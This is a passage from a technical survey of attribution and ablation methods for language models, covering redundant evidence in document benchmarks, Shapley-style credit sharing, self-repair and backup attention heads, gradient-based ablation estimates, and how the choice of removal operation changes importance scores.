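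In the main sample of 154 questions, 19.5% had at least one strict copy. In a larger sample, the share was 54% for financial reports and 4% for tutorial slides. In the other benchmark, which gives the model 15 retrieved passages and images to choose from, 28% of questions had an unlisted item that was enough to establish a required fact.

These figures are probably too low. A language model did the annotation, and two people independently checked 60 of the questions. They confirmed most of the copies but also found some that the model had missed. Adjusting for this raises both rates to roughly a third, though the adjustment is based on only 15 questions per benchmark for which the model had found no copies.

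### Masking one copy, then all of them

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether deleting one copy of a fact reveals that an answer depends on it. They used 56 facts with a copy on another page and 98 control facts that seemed to appear only once. Each prompt contained every page with the listed evidence or a selected copy, plus enough distractor pages to make six. Three models read images of the pages with grey boxes over the masked lines, and a fourth read the text with a placeholder for those lines.

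The researchers considered only questions that a model answered correctly with nothing masked. They first masked the evidence the benchmark lists, then every copy they had identified. The redundancy effect is the share of these answers that stay correct after the first step but not after the second.

| Model | Answers | Correct with listed evidence masked | Correct with all copies masked | Redundancy effect | Controls correct with listed evidence masked |
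| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% | 11% |

For 41% to 56% of the answers, a single deletion would wrongly suggest that the answer doesn't depend on the fact. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so damage to the page doesn't explain the result. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for Qwen2.5-VL runs from 37% to 75%. The prompts were designed to contain a copy, so these percentages do not apply to documents in general.

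Two models failed a validity check that the researchers had set in advance. The check allowed at most 20% of the controls that a model couldn't answer without the document to survive the mask, but 20.4% survived for InternVL3 and 28.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. In most of these cases, the fact was still visible elsewhere, such as in a picture. This makes the redundancy effect look smaller, because an answer that survives both masks doesn't count towards it.

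Masking one copy may also have made the correct answer less probable without changing the model's answer, and accuracy doesn't measure that drop. The experiment therefore shows how often a test based on changed answers fails, but not how often a leave-one-out score in log-probability would be close to zero.

Even masking all the copies doesn't show which one the model used. If the model took the figure from page 7, it could still get the figure from page 34 when page 7 was masked, and vice versa.

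A researcher has to find every copy of a fact before masking them all. Yuan and colleagues automated this search. They had a model write down the fact, searched for similar passages and asked the model whether each one established the same fact. Masking the passages it accepted reduced the share of answers that survived from 76–86% to 32–38% in three models. Masking the annotated copies in equally large blocks reduced it to 20–24%. Across whole documents, the search found only about 55% of the pages with copies.

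A simpler rule, masking every block that contains the key number or phrase, reduced survival further, to 8–21%. But it masked three times as much of the page and made the model wrong on 9.5% of the controls it had answered correctly, compared with 3.3% when only the checked passages were masked. Deleting too much at once can make an answer look dependent on a fact when it actually depended on something nearby.

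### Benchmarks and safeguards built on single deletions

Some benchmarks use single deletions to decide what counts as correct evidence. DocAttriBench masks each element of a page in turn and selects the one whose removal most lowers the probability a model assigns to the answer. It then filters out ambiguous cases, including those where the page repeats the information.

Yuan and colleagues found that this benchmark included 78 of their 115 annotated questions without a copy (68%), but only 11 of the 30 with one (37%). The pattern held for every type of evidence, including text and tables. This is only an association, because the researchers didn't have the filter's records and couldn't confirm that every question had been a candidate. If the filter is responsible, the benchmark contains too few of the questions on which single deletions fail, and leave-one-out methods will look better on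 it than on ordinary documents.

Redundancy also affects a safeguard called EVICT, which masks the part of a document that a model cites and withholds the answer if the answer stays the same. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the evidence listed by the benchmark, this test would withhold 86% of its correct answers when a copy of the evidence was present, compared with 16% for the controls. In practice, only 18% of the boxes the model drew to mark its evidence overlapped with the fact, so this calculation shows how the test works in principle, not how a working system would perform.

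### Sharing credit among copies

ContextCite deletes passages at random, with a coin toss for each, and fits an additive LASSO surrogate to the log-probability of the original answer, so its weights approximate Banzhaf values. If a fact is stated twice, each copy should therefore get half the weight that a single statement would get. If it is stated three times, each copy should get a quarter.

Yuan and colleagues found this kind of sharing when they ran ContextCite on the text model with 128 random deletions per prompt. When a copy was present, the listed evidence received about a third of its weight in the controls, while all the copies together received about as much as a single control. The best-ranked piece of listed evidence fell from an average rank of 2.7 to 13.0, so someone who read only the top few sources could easily miss it. The estimates were noisy, with a rank correlation of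 only 0.46 between scores from 64 and 128 deletions.

Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT can match ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less compute. But they measured accuracy by agreement with leave-one-out, which puts ContextCite at a disadvantage because it approximates Banzhaf values. The result shows that AttriBoT uses less compute to find sources with high leave-one-out scores, but not which method better predicts the effect of deleting several sources.

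MaxShapley shares credit for a different reason, which is to pay publishers whose pages contribute to an AI-generated answer. Patel and colleagues object that leave-one-out gives too little credit to sources with the same evidence. Their method divides an answer into key points and has a language model rate how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is

U(S) = Σ (weight of key point j) × (highest support score for j among the sources in S)

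A source adds value if it supports a new key point, but not if it only repeats another source's evidence. This structure makes exact Shapley values easy to calculate. Suppose three sources support a key point with scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. All three split the range from 0 to 0.2 equally, the top two split the range from 0.2 to 0.6, and the strongest gets the rest. Their shares are about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07, whereas their leave-one-out scores are 0.4, 0 and 0. If the second source also scored 1.0, the top two would receive about 0.47 each, and all three leave-one-out scores would be zero.

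The formula handles overlap between sources well, but it cannot represent two sources that support a key point only when read together. Each may receive a low support score, and taking the higher one understates their joint value.

In tests with six sources per question, MaxShapley's top-ranked sources had an overlap of 0.88 with human relevance labels on one dataset. MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values from graded answers. It also outperformed leave-one-out on all three datasets, but the methods were judged against human labels and exact Shapley values, which both favour methods that credit every relevant source.

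*Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) describes compute as the main obstacle to using Shapley values in RAG. According to Patel and colleagues, KernelSHAP was more accurate and efficient in that study than other approximations of the Shapley value. KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear surrogate to the scores of sampled subsets.

With only a few documents, approximation may be unnecessary. Five documents have 32 subsets, so a researcher can score every subset and calculate all importance measures and interactions exactly. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) found that Shapley-style scores for retrieved documents were nearly binary, with consistently high scores for relevant documents and scores close to zero for the rest. Because retrieved documents often overlap,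 they left out a step of KernelSHAP that assumes the documents are independent.

High scores for two documents don't show whether the answer needs both or whether either would be enough. The workshop slides for *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) recommend examining interactions among the highest-scoring documents and suggest Shapley interactions as one way to do so.

### When the model already knows the answer

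Deleting every copy of a fact from the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned in training. This knowledge works like another copy of the fact that no change to the prompt can remove, and it is part of the baseline in the expansion into terms. If the model is already certain of the answer without any documents, every deletion score can be close to zero, even if the model took the answer from a passage.

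Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether attribution methods can distinguish claims that come from the context from claims that come from the model's memory. They found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, changed it to a false value throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They classified the claim as coming from the context if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it gave the original one.

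The first version of the test left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could still read "2016 Summer Olympics" in a title after the text below it had changed to 2029. This made answers from the context look as if they came from memory. Correcting the problem roughly halved the measured share of claims from memory. In the corrected test, the share ranged from 1.2% in the smallest of six models to 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. The four larger models attached citations to 89% or more of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the context.

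Abbas and colleagues then compared ten attribution methods on the same claims. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it correctly orders a random pair of claims, one from memory and one from the context. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the six models.

| What the method measures | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Change in the prediction at the disputed value when all passages are missing | 0.79 |
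| Change in the probability of the whole sentence or answer when all passages are missing | 0.67–0.70 |
| Passage-level methods, including leave-one-out | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

Using the largest drop from removing any single passage, Abbas and colleagues found that leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across the models. On Qwen2.5-7B, leave-one-out scored 0.541 and ContextCite scored 0.507 (interval 0.413 to 0.605), so neither method has a clear advantage, and ContextCite's random deletions did not solve the problem. Abbas and colleagues explain that removing a passage removes support for every possible value at once. If other passages or the model's memory can still supply the answer, the drop is small regardless of where the answer came from.

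The best signal in the table is also a deletion score, which measures how removing all the passages together affects one token. A sentence-level score averages over about a dozen tokens, most of them unrelated to the disputed value. Removing the passages together and scoring a single token both seem to help. The score's advantage over leave-one-out was statistically significant in four of the six models.

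The result for support matters for methods such as MaxShapley, which also judge whether a source agrees with the answer. Abbas and colleagues did not test MaxShapley, but it could credit a passage that merely agrees with an answer the model drew from its training. This may be acceptable for dividing payments among publishers, but not for explaining how the model produced its answer.

An AUROC of 0.79 also overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers already knew which value to examine. When they scored every number in the answer, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Flagging claims as coming from memory did not improve overall accuracy in identifying their origin for any of the six models, because too many flags were wrong.

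The signal mainly detects whether a fact is stored in the model, not whether the model used it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the edited passage for 191 of them. Among these 220 claims, the AUROC was only 0.65.

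## Ablating heads, layers and learned features

Researchers can also ablate a model's components to find which ones produced an answer. Unlike deleting a sentence from the prompt, which leaves the other sentences unchanged, ablating an attention head in layer 9 changes the input to every later layer, and the components there may produce different outputs in response. A small effect on the answer can therefore mean that the head does nothing on this prompt, that another head supplies the same information, or that later components compensated for the loss.

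### Direct and total effects

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final sum. If the scale of that sum is held fixed, the logit of the right answer is the sum of one contribution from each component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) defines the direct effect of an ablation as the change in the output when every other component keeps its original value. A leave-one-out score measures the total effect, which also includes the responses of later components.

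Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two. If we write both effects as drops,

LOO(i) = DE(i) − R(i)

where DE(i) is the direct effect and R(i) is the self-repair. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. For a helpful head, R(i) can also be negative, which means that later components relied on the head and now do worse. The early layers in McGrath and colleagues' model are an example, since ablating them had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

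For two components, let R(i, j) be the compensation from all the others when both are gone. The joint drop is DE(i) + DE(j) − R(i, j), so the direct effects cancel out of the interaction:

I(i, j) = R(i, j) − R(i) − R(j)

Two heads that each raise the logit of "Mary" by 1 can therefore do the same thing without interacting, in which case removing both lowers the logit by 2. They interact only if removing one changes what other components contribute.

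McGrath and colleagues describe two toy circuits in which removing a component, x, has no total effect. In both, the output is x + f, and x is normally 1. In one, f is an eraser that always cancels x, so f = −x. In the other, f is a backup that adds nothing when x is 1 and adds 1 when x is missing. The other rows of this table follow from these definitions.

| | Eraser | Backup |
| --- | --- | --- |
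| Output with both in place | 0 | 1 |
| Direct effect of x | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score of x | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out score of f | −1 | 0 |
| Joint drop | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | −1 | −1 |

The interaction is −1 in both circuits, but only the backup does the same job as x, so a negative interaction inside a model is not enough to establish redundancy. The drop from removing x and f together distinguishes the two cases. Removing f alone also distinguishes them, because it raises the output if f is an eraser.

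### Name movers and their backups

The best-known backup heads come from the "Mary and John" task, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls indirect object identification. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. Across 100,000 prompts, the model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the other name, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

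Wang and colleagues measured direct effects with a method they call path patching:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and record every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again, with one head's output taken from the other version and all other heads frozen at their original outputs.
3. Let the MLP blocks recompute, and record the change in the margin.

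This "direct" effect includes paths through MLP blocks, which McGrath and colleagues' definition excludes.

Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the margin most. At the last position in the prompt, these heads attend mainly to the right name and copy it, so Wang and colleagues call them name movers. When the researchers simulated full attention to a single name, each of the three heads put that name among its top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call these two negative name movers and suggest that they keep the model from being overconfident.

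The researchers then knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over prompts with unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the damaged model, they found eight heads, the backup name movers, that now contributed directly to the answer. Four of these behaved much like the original name movers, but the others attended to different combinations of names. Both negative heads also counted less against the right name than before, and 10.7 began to count in its favour.

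Gong and colleagues examined one backup head, 10.6, more closely. It contributed 0.07 to the margin in the intact model and 0.21 after they removed the name movers. It would have seemed unimportant by both its direct effect and its leave-one-out score, but it already gave the right name an attention weight of 0.29 in the intact model. Attention to that name distinguished backup heads from others with an AUROC of 0.96. This worked because the researchers already knew what a name-copying head should attend to.

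*From Correlation to Cause* ran the reverse test, inserting one head's output from the original prompt into a run with different names. Head 9.9 restored 102% of the lost margin, 9.6 restored 32% and 10.0 restored 11%, while 10.7 had an effect of −54%. A single head can therefore be enough to restore the answer even if the model can do without it, as in the OR example.

MLP blocks show a similar contrast between single and joint removal. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on the task when they knocked out any one MLP block after the first, but could not do it when they knocked out all of those blocks together.

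### Testing a circuit with joint knockouts

Wang and colleagues grouped 26 heads into a circuit, a set of components meant to explain how the model does the task. When they knocked out every other head, the circuit kept 87% of the margin. They call this faithfulness, although the test covers only one removal. A smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads did about as well.

They proposed a second test, completeness, to detect missing backups. It removes the same group K from the circuit and from the full model, then compares the remaining margins. If the model contains two identical pathways and the circuit includes only one, removing that pathway disables the circuit, while the full model still works through the other. A complete circuit should match the full model's margin for every possible K.

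Testing every group would take too many runs, so they tested random groups, whole classes of heads, and groups that a search algorithm chose to maximize the gap between the circuit and the full model. The 26-head circuit passed the first two tests, while the smaller circuit failed. But the search found groups for which the 26-head circuit and the full model differed by up to 3.09 logits, 87% of the original margin. Most of these groups mixed heads from several classes, so removing one class at a time would have missed them.

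### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had caused the backup behaviour. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which could train the rest to work without them. McGrath and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual statements to complete, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's original top answer.

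McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. When they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, the heads in layer 20 contributed more than before, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They call this the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also contributed to the recovery by lowering it less when the ablated layer was no longer promoting that answer.

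In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that directly contributed 1.0 would have a leave-one-out score of about 0.3. Compensation was most predictable from the direct effect at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of its variance, though this doesn't mean that 92% of the loss was restored. By that depth, nearly all of the compensation came from the MLP blocks, so the image of new heads growing fits the earlier layers better.

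### Self-repair on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual statements are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads on general text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For Pythia-1B, they used one million tokens from its training data. They measured self-repair on the 2% of tokens where the ablated head's direct effect was largest, to avoid averaging over text where the head did nothing.

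Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. A head's average leave-one-out score can therefore be near zero even when removing it greatly improves some predictions and worsens others.

Even heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although in some of these models no head or MLP block comes after them. The cause is layer normalization. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and all the remaining contributions grow. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor afterwards,

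change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × DE(i)

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to be compensated for, although no other component has changed its output.

In one head of Pythia-160M, the ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across many layers, the repair from normalization averaged about 30% of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because such fractions can become extreme when the direct effect is small. Normalization also multiplies nearly all the logits by the same factor, so it can raise the right answer's logit but, unlike a backup head, can rarely restore that answer to first place after another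 has overtaken it.

Rushing and Nanda also traced the MLP response to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They call the neuron's response anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, where each layer has 11,008 neurons, on over 40% of the tokens they examined, the single most active repairing neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But different neurons responded on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the selected tokens, so a researcher can't identify one fixed set of repairing neurons and remove it in every later experiment.

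### Why models repair themselves

It is unclear why a model would learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself might occasionally break components, which would make backups useful. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer corrects errors in the answer computed so far, so if an early head doesn't copy the right name, a later one does. They found that backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text without ablation, which supports this explanation. However, some basic heads, such as those that copy the previous token, don't seem to have replacements.

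Some of the repair may serve no purpose. The repair from normalization follows from the model's arithmetic, and other cases may be side effects of putting the model in a state that never occurred in training.

Rushing and Nanda consider the damage to circuit research limited, because a few heads have much larger effects than the rest and still stand out after losing part of their measured effect. This argument is reasonable when repair is partial. It doesn't apply to a dormant backup, which has a small effect to begin with, or to a narrow task on which repair is almost complete, such as the one Wang and colleagues studied.

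### Repair or reduced opposition in other models

Several papers from 2026 examine whether compensating components take over the job of the ablated ones. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that many of them already push against the answer in the intact model. On the "Mary and John" task, this was true of all seven heads that followed the paper's proposed rule for responses to ablation. These heads are more like the erasers in the toy circuits than the backups, so removing them together with the name movers would cause less damage than if they were backups.

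Both mechanisms can operate in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. As the remaining retrieval heads contributed less, the backup response grew, while copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of words the model would otherwise copy, had less effect. By the tenth removal, hardly any suppression was left. Reduced suppression can therefore offset early losses but not later ones, which is one reason single removals can underestimate the effect of removing many heads.

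The same study then blocked only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads. This made the copy-suppression heads' contributions less negative but had little effect on the backup heads. The backup heads must therefore depend on something else that the full ablation changes, perhaps a signal that passes through intermediate components.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether whole layers oppose each other in seven model families. It compared the directions of consecutive layers' outputs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for exact opposites. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before it. GPT-2 and Phi didn't show this pattern, so results from GPT-2 may not apply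 to newer models.

Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's output before it reached the next. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and reducing the output weakened the opposition roughly linearly. When they removed the output completely, the next layer often produced some of the missing content instead. This resembles the Hydra effect, but they caution that it may be a separate kind of self-repair and that complete removal puts the model in an unnatural state.

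Cosine similarity also doesn't show how much of a lost logit the next layer restores. Interactions across layers contributed only a small share in the head-pruning experiments, but those experiments left the MLP blocks in place, and Patrawala and colleagues found that MLP blocks carry out most of the correction.

### Learned features in GPT-2

*From Correlation to Cause* used a small sparse autoencoder, with 1,024 features, to analyse GPT-2 small's residual stream at layer 9, at the position where the model predicts the name. Each of the 16 names in the prompts had at least one feature that was much more active when that name was the right answer. Ablating one of these features caused a drop of 0.67 logits on the prompts for its name. The study also ablated the most selective features together.

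| Features ablated | Mean margin | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 3 | 3.54 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Accuracy fell after the first ablation and then stayed the same, which is consistent with the model getting one prompt in 64 wrong each time. If the 16 names were equally common as answers, ablating a feature should lower the mean margin over all prompts by about 0.04 when it lowers the margin by 0.67 on prompts with that feature's name as the answer. Ablating ten features for ten different names should lower the mean by about 0.42, and the measured drop was 0.39. The comparison is rough, because the average single drop is 0.89 in another part of the study, which would predict a joint drop of 0.56. Still, the joint drop should be small even without redundancy, so a small drop is weak evidence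 that the features compensate for one another.

The model keeps most of its margin on Mary's prompts after losing Mary's feature, plausibly because the circuit has redundant pathways. The ablation affects only the final position at layer 9. Name mover 10.0 and six of the eight backups are in layers 10 and 11, where they can still copy the name from its original position in the prompt.

Another possibility is that the ablated feature contains only part of the information about Mary. The fifteen features explain 31% of the variance in the model's activity at that point, compared with 99.7% for the full autoencoder. This gap doesn't prove that the name features are incomplete, since the rest of the activity may concern the place, the object or the grammar. Names that the autoencoder had not seen in training provide better evidence. Three other features responded most strongly to these names,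 including one that was active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. Features shared across names could also carry information about Mary.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by ablating Mary's feature on her prompts, then replacing all the activity at that position. Any additional drop would come from information that the feature had missed. Also ablating the later name-copying heads would show how much they had contributed to the answer. Ablating matched control features would help rule out general damage.

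The effect of ablating a single feature also depended on the prompt's wording. With prompts of the form "it was John who handed a drink to", the features were still active, but the average drop in the margin from ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A feature can therefore still reliably indicate a name even when removing it has less effect.

### Estimating single ablations from gradients

Attribution patching extends the gradient estimate of a single ablation to any replacement output:

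estimated drop = (original output − replacement output) × gradient

If the replacement value is zero, this is the h × gradient formula. Taking replacement values from another prompt requires one more forward pass, regardless of the number of components.

Attribution patching's estimate fails when the effect of a change is not proportional to its size. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the score for the first is 10 higher than for the second. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.99995. If an ablation makes the scores equal, the weight falls to 0.5. Attribution patching uses the slope at the original point, which is close to zero, so it predicts a fall of only 0.0005, about a thousand times too small.

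A refinement called AtP* corrects this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps that follow. It also addresses errors that arise when effects cancel. Suppose a component contributes 3.0 directly and, according to the gradient estimate, causes a later layer to subtract 2.9. The estimated drop from ablating the component is then 0.1. If the later layer actually subtracts only 1.0, the true drop is 2.0, and a researcher using the estimate would wrongly dismiss the component.

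AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When it blocks the layer responsible for the subtraction, the estimate rises to 3.0, which raises the average. The average is useful for choosing which components to actually ablate, but it no longer approximates the drop that ablation would cause.

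Integrated gradients can also be applied to components by averaging the slope at several points between the original output and the replacement. This helps with backups that respond only to a large drop in the component's output. Suppose the model's output is x + b, where x is normally 1 and the backup is b = max(0, 1 − 2x). The backup stays at zero until x falls below one half, then rises to 1 as x reaches zero. The slope at x = 1 is 1, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 1. As x goes from 1 to 0, the slope is 1 over the first half and −1 over the second. The average is zero, which is the correct leave-one-out score.

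This works if only the component under study moves along the path and everything after it is recomputed. Some versions save computation by moving many components together, which changes what they measure. For an OR of two features, with score x + y − xy, moving one feature at a time gives each a value of 0, its leave-one-out score. Moving both together gives each a value of 1/2, and these add up to the joint drop of 1, but neither matches the effect of ablating one feature alone.

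Even perfect estimates of each ablation's individual effect do not determine the joint effect. In the example with x and its backup b, removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, just as in a model whose output is always 1. Removing both lowers the output to 0 in the example but does not change it in the model with constant output.

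## How the way of removing a feature changes the result

The effect of removing a feature is undefined until the researcher chooses a replacement. For example, say an attention head's output is a single number and the score is twice that number. If the output is 3 on the current prompt, 2.5 on average and 4 on one other prompt, then zero ablation lowers the score by 6, mean ablation lowers it by 1, and inserting the output from the other prompt raises it by 2. All three results are correct, but they measure different things. Zero ablation measures the head's whole contribution, whereas mean ablation measures only the effect of its departure from its average output. A head that does the same necessary job on every prompt can therefore look essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation.

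Interactions also depend on the replacement. If the score is the product of x and y, and a researcher replaces them with a and b, the interaction is

I(x, y) = (x − a) × (y − b)

When x and y are both 3, replacing them with zero gives an interaction of 9, which indicates complementarity. If x averages 2 and y averages 4, replacing them with these averages gives −1, which would normally indicate redundancy. An additive score has no interaction, whatever fixed values replace the features.

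### What each operation asks

| Removal operation | Question it answers | What may be unnatural |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting text | What would the model do with a shorter text? | Broken grammar, and every later word in a new position |
| Mask token | What if the model knew a word was there, but not which one? | The token itself, if the model never saw it in training |
| Attention mask | What if no other position could read this word? | A gap in the sequence of positions |
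| Zero ablation | What if this component added nothing? | The input to later components that normally receive a steady signal |
| Mean ablation | What if its output didn't vary with the prompt? | An average that no real prompt produces |
| Resample ablation | What if it had responded to another prompt? | A conflict between that prompt and this one |
| Optimal ablation | How well could the rest of the model do without its information? | Usually less than the others, but the constant can still mislead later components |

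Deleting a word and masking attention to it both remove the word, but deletion also shifts the position of every word after it. If a model relies on word positions, the score may change even when the deleted word carried no relevant information.

### Strange inputs

A model may respond badly to an altered text because the text has lost information or because it is out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. Hase and colleagues credit Hooker and colleagues with the most concrete version of the concern that a fall in performance could have either cause.

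They consider that argument incomplete. They say the cause of the drop is clear in a single trained model, because the researcher replaced some words and the prediction changed. They object instead that the size of the drop depends on factors people don't expect an importance score to reflect, such as the random numbers that set the model's initial weights.

Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, and the training data has no label for that input. Suppose two models both give "excellent" a 0.99 probability of being positive, but the first gives the mask token 0.5 and the second gives it 0.9. The word's leave-one-out score is 0.49 in the first model and 0.09 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

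Hase and colleagues compared how different removal operations affect accuracy. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two tasks, judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, using the same tokens for each operation. Accuracy fell least with attention masks and mask tokens, and the better of the two beat the third-best operation by up to 5.5 percentage points. For BERT on sentiment, accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zero embeddings than with mask tokens.

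Marginalising was often more than 10 points worse than the best operation. This is surprising because it replaces words with plausible alternatives, which should look the most natural. Accuracy may be a poor measure of how strange the altered text is here, since a fluent replacement can introduce evidence for the wrong answer.

### Training models to expect missing words

Hase and colleagues propose counterfactual training as the remedy. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy with the original label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. The model therefore learned what to predict when most of the words were missing.

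This reduced accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between operations. The reported exception was a gap of 2.2 points between attention masks and zero embeddings when 80% of the tokens were missing.

Counterfactual training changed the importance results much more than it changed ordinary accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, Hase and colleagues used random search to find the words whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. The drop averaged 55.8 points in standard models and 31.6 in counterfactually trained ones. On the sentence-pair task, Anchors, which searches for a set of words that fixes the prediction, was better than LIME at finding words sufficient to sustain the prediction in standard models, but worse in counterfactually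 trained ones.

Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs can more easily push a model's confidence to an extreme. That is plausible, but the training could also have changed which words the models use. A model that must often answer from 5% of a text may learn several ways of reaching the same answer, much as Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had created backup heads. Smaller drops after counterfactual training could therefore mean that the inputs are less unfamiliar to the model, that the model has more redundant ways of answering, or both.

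Feng and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models to be uncertain about reduced inputs. A text with most of its words missing has no single correct response, so the scores depend partly on the training target chosen.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a similar requirement in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of interventions, and the model must have been trained on, or explicitly regularized for, the altered states that define the scores. Scores that accurately predict the effects of masking therefore aren't faithful if the model never learned to handle masks. Someone studying a finished model will find this requirement hard to meet, because retraining the model produces a different one.

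### Why next-token models are a special case

BERT was trained to fill in masked words, so its training data included ordinary sentences with mask tokens in them. Autoregressive models, such as GPT-2 and Gemma, were trained only to predict the next token, so mask tokens and missing words were much rarer in their training data.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replaced words instead of removing them. They trained Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J-6B as editors. Each model learned to restore texts with 5% to 50% of their tokens masked, given the label of the original text. The researchers could then give the editor a different label to produce a fluent alternative.

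They tested six attribution methods on two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each classification task and the other a general instruction-following model. The procedure was:

1. Rank the tokens in a text with an attribution method.
2. Mask the top 10%, and ask an editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits the model's second-choice label.
3. If Gemma's answer doesn't change, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

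The fewer tokens the editor needs to change, the more faithful they consider the attribution method.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how strange each altered text was by using Gemma to calculate its probability. They counted a text as out of distribution if it was less probable than 99% of a sample of original texts. This table shows the results for short film reviews when leave-one-out scores determined which tokens were changed, averaged over changes to between 10% and 50% of the text.

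| Replacement | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-following Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text from Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Text from Pythia-2.8B | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Text from GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 10.9% |
| Deletion | 2.3% | 32.8% |
| Attention mask | 0.1% | 62.6% |
| Mask token | 0.5% | 93.3% |
| Unknown-word token | 1.8% | 97.3% |

For the instruction-following model, replacing words with mask tokens made almost every review out of distribution. Hase and colleagues recommended mask tokens and attention masks for standard BERT-type models, so their advice doesn't apply to this model. Deleting words made fewer reviews out of distribution, but the share depended on which words were deleted. Deleting the words selected using KernelSHAP made 81.4% of the texts out of distribution.

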